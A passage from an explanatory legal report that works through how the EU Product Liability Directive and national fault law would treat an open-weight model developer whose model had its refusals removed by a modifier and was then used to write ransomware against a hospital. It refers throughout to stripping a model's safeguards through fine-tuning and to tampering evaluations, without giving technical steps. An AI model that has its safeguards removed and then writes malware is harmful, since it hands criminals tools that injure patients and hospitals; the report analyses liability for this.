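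Member states had until 9 December to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts and the other twelve had not published one. Germany published its Act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although the responsible department had indicated it would meet the deadline (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

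If the patient lived in a country that missed the deadline, she generally couldn't rely on the directive itself against a private company. The court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she might have a claim against the state for acting late.

### Whether weights are a product

The adopted text of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product, and its recitals name AI systems. But information is not a product, and the recitals exclude the content of e-books and media files, as well as "the mere source code of software".

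The company could argue that a file of weights is only information. The patient would reply that the recitals concern software that causes damage when it runs, and that people download weights in order to run them. Her argument is stronger if the company also published the code to run the model. Even if the court saw the weights as only part of a larger system, the directive covers defective components, including intangible ones.

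The company could also argue that the model merely wrote source code, which the criminals then ran. This argument seems weak, because the patient is suing over the model, not the code it wrote. The argument would be stronger if the model had only given the criminals written advice.

### Free weights and commercial activity

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Recital 14 describes such software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve it. A behavioural-use licence takes away some of those freedoms, so a model released under one would probably not qualify. A model under Apache 2.0 might not qualify either if the developer withheld its training code and data, depending on what a court decides counts as the model's "source code".

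A developer that loses the exclusion can still avoid liability as a manufacturer by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, both of which require a commercial activity. A university that published weights purely for research could therefore avoid liability even if its licence was restrictive.

Supplying software free of charge can still be commercial. Under recital 14, uploading software to an open repository is not commercial in itself, but supplying it in exchange for money or personal data is, unless the developer uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. Greenberg Traurig's *New German Product Liability Regime* (2026) concluded from similar wording in the German draft that the exemption covers only genuinely non-commercial settings. A download page that collects names and email addresses for marketing could therefore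 bring a release within the directive, even though developers also use such pages to prove that people accepted their licences.

The directive doesn't specifically address a company that gives away weights and sells online access to the same model. The company would argue that these are separate activities and that nobody pays for the weights. The patient would probably still win this point, because recital 26 treats products given away in a sponsoring campaign as commercial, and free weights can likewise attract paying customers.

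Firms that build on a non-commercial model get no such protection. If the hospital software firm sold a product containing a university's open-source model, the firm would be liable for defects in the model, but the university would not.

### Whose losses count

Only natural persons can claim compensation for their own losses under the directive. The hospital therefore cannot recover its lost revenue or the cost of restoring patient records, and the directive also excludes data that people use professionally. The patient can claim for her paralysis, including medical costs and lost income, and for pain and suffering if national law allows it. An insurer that has already paid her may be able to take over her claim.

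Someone who lost only money to a scam written with an altered model would have no claim under the directive, which does not cover purely financial loss. Someone whose mental health was harmed by a fake intimate image might have a claim if doctors recognised the harm.

### Whether the model was defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Unlike in many American states, the patient doesn't have to propose a reasonable alternative design. But a judge may find it hard to decide what safety the public is entitled to expect without considering what developers can build.

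The company would argue that nobody is entitled to expect a safeguard that no developer knows how to make. The patient would answer that the public is entitled to expect companies not to publish tools that strangers can easily turn against hospitals, and that the company could have kept the weights private if it couldn't make its model safe enough to publish. The directive does not settle which argument should prevail.

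The court must also consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The examples in recital 31 are mild, such as a machine operator losing concentration or the typical behaviour of children. Recital 46 refers to use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Using a model to write ransomware is predictable but unlawful, so the company has a strong argument that this use isn't reasonably foreseeable in the legal sense.

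The patient could reply that removing a model's refusals is often lawful, and predictable given the thousands of altered models online, so the model became dangerous through foreseeable behaviour before the criminals used it. She could also cite recital 55, under which a manufacturer remains fully liable for a defective product even if a third party exploited a cybersecurity vulnerability in it. The drafters evidently did not think that crime always excuses the manufacturer. However, the hardest part of her case may be that such a vulnerability typically lets an outsider attack someone else's product, whereas these criminals were using their own copy of the model.

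A warning that people can remove the safeguards would not be enough to protect the company because, under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The patient could not prove a defect merely by showing that a better-protected model came out later.

### Whether the modifier becomes the manufacturer

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially, is liable as its manufacturer. If product safety law sets a threshold for what counts as a substantial modification of the product, that threshold applies. The Commission's one-third compute guideline is a poor candidate for that threshold because it isn't binding and was written to allocate duties under the AI Act.

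Where no threshold exists, a modification is substantial under the European Union's directive only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk. Removing refusals clearly increases the risk, but a company that ran a tampering evaluation before release would have foreseen the change. Careful testing by the company could therefore prevent the modifier from becoming liable. Recital 39 omits the foresight condition and treats any modification that changes the risk profile as substantial, but a recital cannot override an article.

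The rule on control may cause developers more trouble. A manufacturer controls any modification that it "authorises or consents to", and Apache 2.0 expressly lets everyone modify the model. Read literally, the rule would put every derivative within the original developer's control. The modifier would then not be liable as a manufacturer, and the original developer could not argue in its defence that a substantial modification had made the model defective after release.

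A court might avoid that result by requiring the manufacturer's consent to the particular change. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to someone connecting another component merely by making this technically possible or by not prohibiting it. But that passage concerns components, and a licence that expressly permits modification does more than fail to prohibit it.

A licence that bans the removal of safeguards would help the company show that it did not consent to their removal. The ban would probably disqualify it from the open-source exclusion, but a commercial developer could not have used that exclusion anyway. The directive therefore gives a commercial developer a reason to include the ban, even if it never expects to enforce it.

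Someone who only uses a model is not on the directive's list of liable parties, although Gomes describes deployers of modified models as liable under it. The pseudonymous modifier is not on the list either if they gave the altered model away as a hobby. A business that sold access to the altered model could be liable. The hospital software firm could be too, since Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI on a company's own data may be a substantial modification. The firm would have a defence if the defect lay in a part of the product that it had not affected, but this would be difficult to prove because fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model.

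### What remains of the developer's liability

The company can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. Whether it can do so depends on how the court defines the defect. If the defect is that the model no longer refuses to write ransomware, whoever modified the model created it. If the defect is that anyone can remove the refusals in minutes, it existed at release, and the modification does not excuse the company.

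The patient would argue for the second description, which fits a claim that the safeguards were inadequate. Her argument would be harder to make if the original model could barely write malware and gained that ability from the modifier's data. The experiments that compare a modification's effect on different base models would then matter as much in Germany as in the United States.

If the company is liable, it may have to pay all of the patient's damages, because under Article 13 a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The hospital is a third party too, so its poor backups would not reduce her award. If her damages were €5 million, the company would owe the full amount, even if a court would have put its share of the fault at only 10%. The company could try to recover some of the money from others. An "as is" clause in its licence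 would not limit what it owed the patient.

The company's liability under the directive normally ends ten years after it places the model on the market, unless the patient has already started proceedings. Copies may remain in use for longer. A substantially modified version that someone puts on the market starts a new ten-year period.

### Disclosure and presumptions

If the patient presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant material, including documents it must compile. She would want any tampering evaluation and any internal warnings about the release. If the company refuses, the court presumes the model was defective. According to A&O Shearman, Germany's Act also lets an independent expert examine secrets such as training data, and the other side initially sees the results only through its lawyers.

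German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, possibly including a host that holds upload records. The law professor Gerhard Wagner had doubted that a national legislature could introduce such a rule, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), a report on an April hearing. Recital 43 supports Germany's choice, because it lists disclosure by third parties among the matters the directive does not regulate. If a third party refuses, the court may be able to penalize it, but the refusal creates no presumption against the company.

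A court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A breach of the AI Act's ban on sexual imagery might help the victim of a fake image, but not a stroke patient. If the company's model posed systemic risk, the patient could point to the Act's duty to assess and reduce that risk, and the court would have to decide whether that duty is a product safety requirement. Breaking the voluntary code of practice would not be enough on its own to trigger the presumption.

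The claimant's most useful presumption applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both. She then has to show only that whatever she cannot prove is likely, and the company can try to rebut the presumption. Under Recital 48, machine learning is an example of complex technology, and claimants should not have to explain how an AI system works.

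This help exists partly because manufacturers usually know more than the people they injure. Open weights weaken that reason, because the patient's expert can download the original model and attack it, and the company may know no more about the altered copy than the patient does. The patient has a better case for a presumption about the training process, which only the company can see. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden proposed wording that could make this presumption easier to obtain, though the wording may conflict with the directive's requirement of uniform rules.

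The directive doesn't give a percentage for "likely", but a 30% chance that better protection would have prevented the attack, as in the American example, would probably be too low. The company could also rebut a presumption with evidence about substitute models. A presumption that safeguards were weak doesn't establish which model the criminals used, so the patient may still lose on that point.

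### A known weakness with no known remedy

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence does not cover a defect that was discoverable but that nobody knew how to fix, so a developer could not rely on it just because nobody knows how to make durable safeguards. Researchers have known for years that fine-tuning removes refusals, so a company could hardly claim that this weakness was undiscoverable in 2027.

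Under Recital 52, this defence depends on the most advanced level of knowledge accessible, not on what the manufacturer actually knew. A developer therefore gains nothing under the defence by avoiding testing, though it may have fewer damaging documents to disclose.

The defence could still succeed if the attack was of a new kind. Suppose a developer filtered dangerous biology from its training data, tested the model against every known form of tampering and published it. Two years later, someone discovered a new way to restore the missing ability. The developer could argue that nobody could have found the weakness at release. The claimant would describe the defect more generally, as vulnerability to tampering, which everyone already knew about. The court would have to decide how specifically to define the defect.

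Member states can vary this defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland excludes it altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. A state could also remove it for a particular category of products, perhaps including highly capable open-weight models, if it showed that the change was proportionate and served the public interest. It would have to notify the Commission and normally wait six months before acting.

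A company's argument that no durable safeguard was possible matters mainly when the court decides what safety the public was entitled to expect. If the court accepts the argument at that stage, the model is not defective and the company needs no defence. Otherwise, the company cannot raise it again as a defence based on the state of knowledge.

### What national fault law adds

The directive leaves claims based on fault to national law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claimants must rely on each country's existing rules.

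Those rules are the hospital's main option for recovering its own losses from the developer. French law broadly requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it, and that damage can include lost revenue. German law mainly protects particular interests, such as health and property, so a German hospital would find lost revenue harder to recover. In either country, the hospital would face the same questions as in an American court about whether the developer took reasonable care and whether another model would have worked for the criminals.

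Fault law may also cover what the company did after release. German courts expect manufacturers to monitor their products and warn of dangers that emerge. A company that learned about a widely used version of its model with the safeguards removed and warned nobody could be at fault even if its original decision to release the model was reasonable.

### Developers and modifiers outside the EU

A German court can generally hear a claim against a foreign company about an injury in Germany. Under EU rules, it would normally apply German law if the patient lives in Germany and the company marketed the model there. Collecting damages is easier if the company has assets in the EU. Otherwise, the patient would have to ask an American court to enforce the German judgment, and the company could contest it there.

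When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also lets her sue certain businesses inside it, including the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative. An open-weight model may have neither. If the company offers downloads directly to Europeans, there may be no separate importer. The AI Act requires many foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, but it exempts open-source models without systemic risk. Germany's parliament has asked the government to consider compulsory insurance for representatives and a privately financed compensation fund.

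If the patient cannot identify a liable business in the EU, she can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable itself. A host that cannot identify a pseudonymous uploader could therefore become liable, but only if it counts as a distributor. A platform that merely connects traders with consumers is liable under this rule only if it appears to be the supplier or to control the supplier. A site that only stores free files from hobbyists would probably not be liable under it.

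None of this brings the anonymous modifier or the ransomware group to court. But the patient would not lose any of her three years to sue while investigators looked for a liable business, because that period starts only when she knows, or should know, which business is liable.

### The German and American claims compared

| Question | German claim under the directive | American claim |
|---|---|---|
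| Must the patient prove carelessness? | No | Yes in negligence, but not always in product liability |
| Are the weights a product? | Probably, if the release was commercial | Unsettled |
| Must she propose an alternative design? | No, though it may influence the judge | Yes, in many states |
| Does removing the safeguards excuse the developer? | Only if the defect arose later and outside its control | Possibly in New York, less likely where courts stress foreseeability |
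| Does other people's fault reduce her award? | No, unless she was also at fault | It depends on the state |
| Does she get help with proof? | Yes, through presumptions the company can rebut | Usually not |
| Can the hospital recover lost revenue? | Not under the directive | Possibly, but with difficulty |

A German court could ask the EU's Court of Justice whether, under the directive, a permissive licence puts other people's modifications within the developer's control. The answer would apply in every member state, whereas a comparable American ruling might bind courts in only one state.
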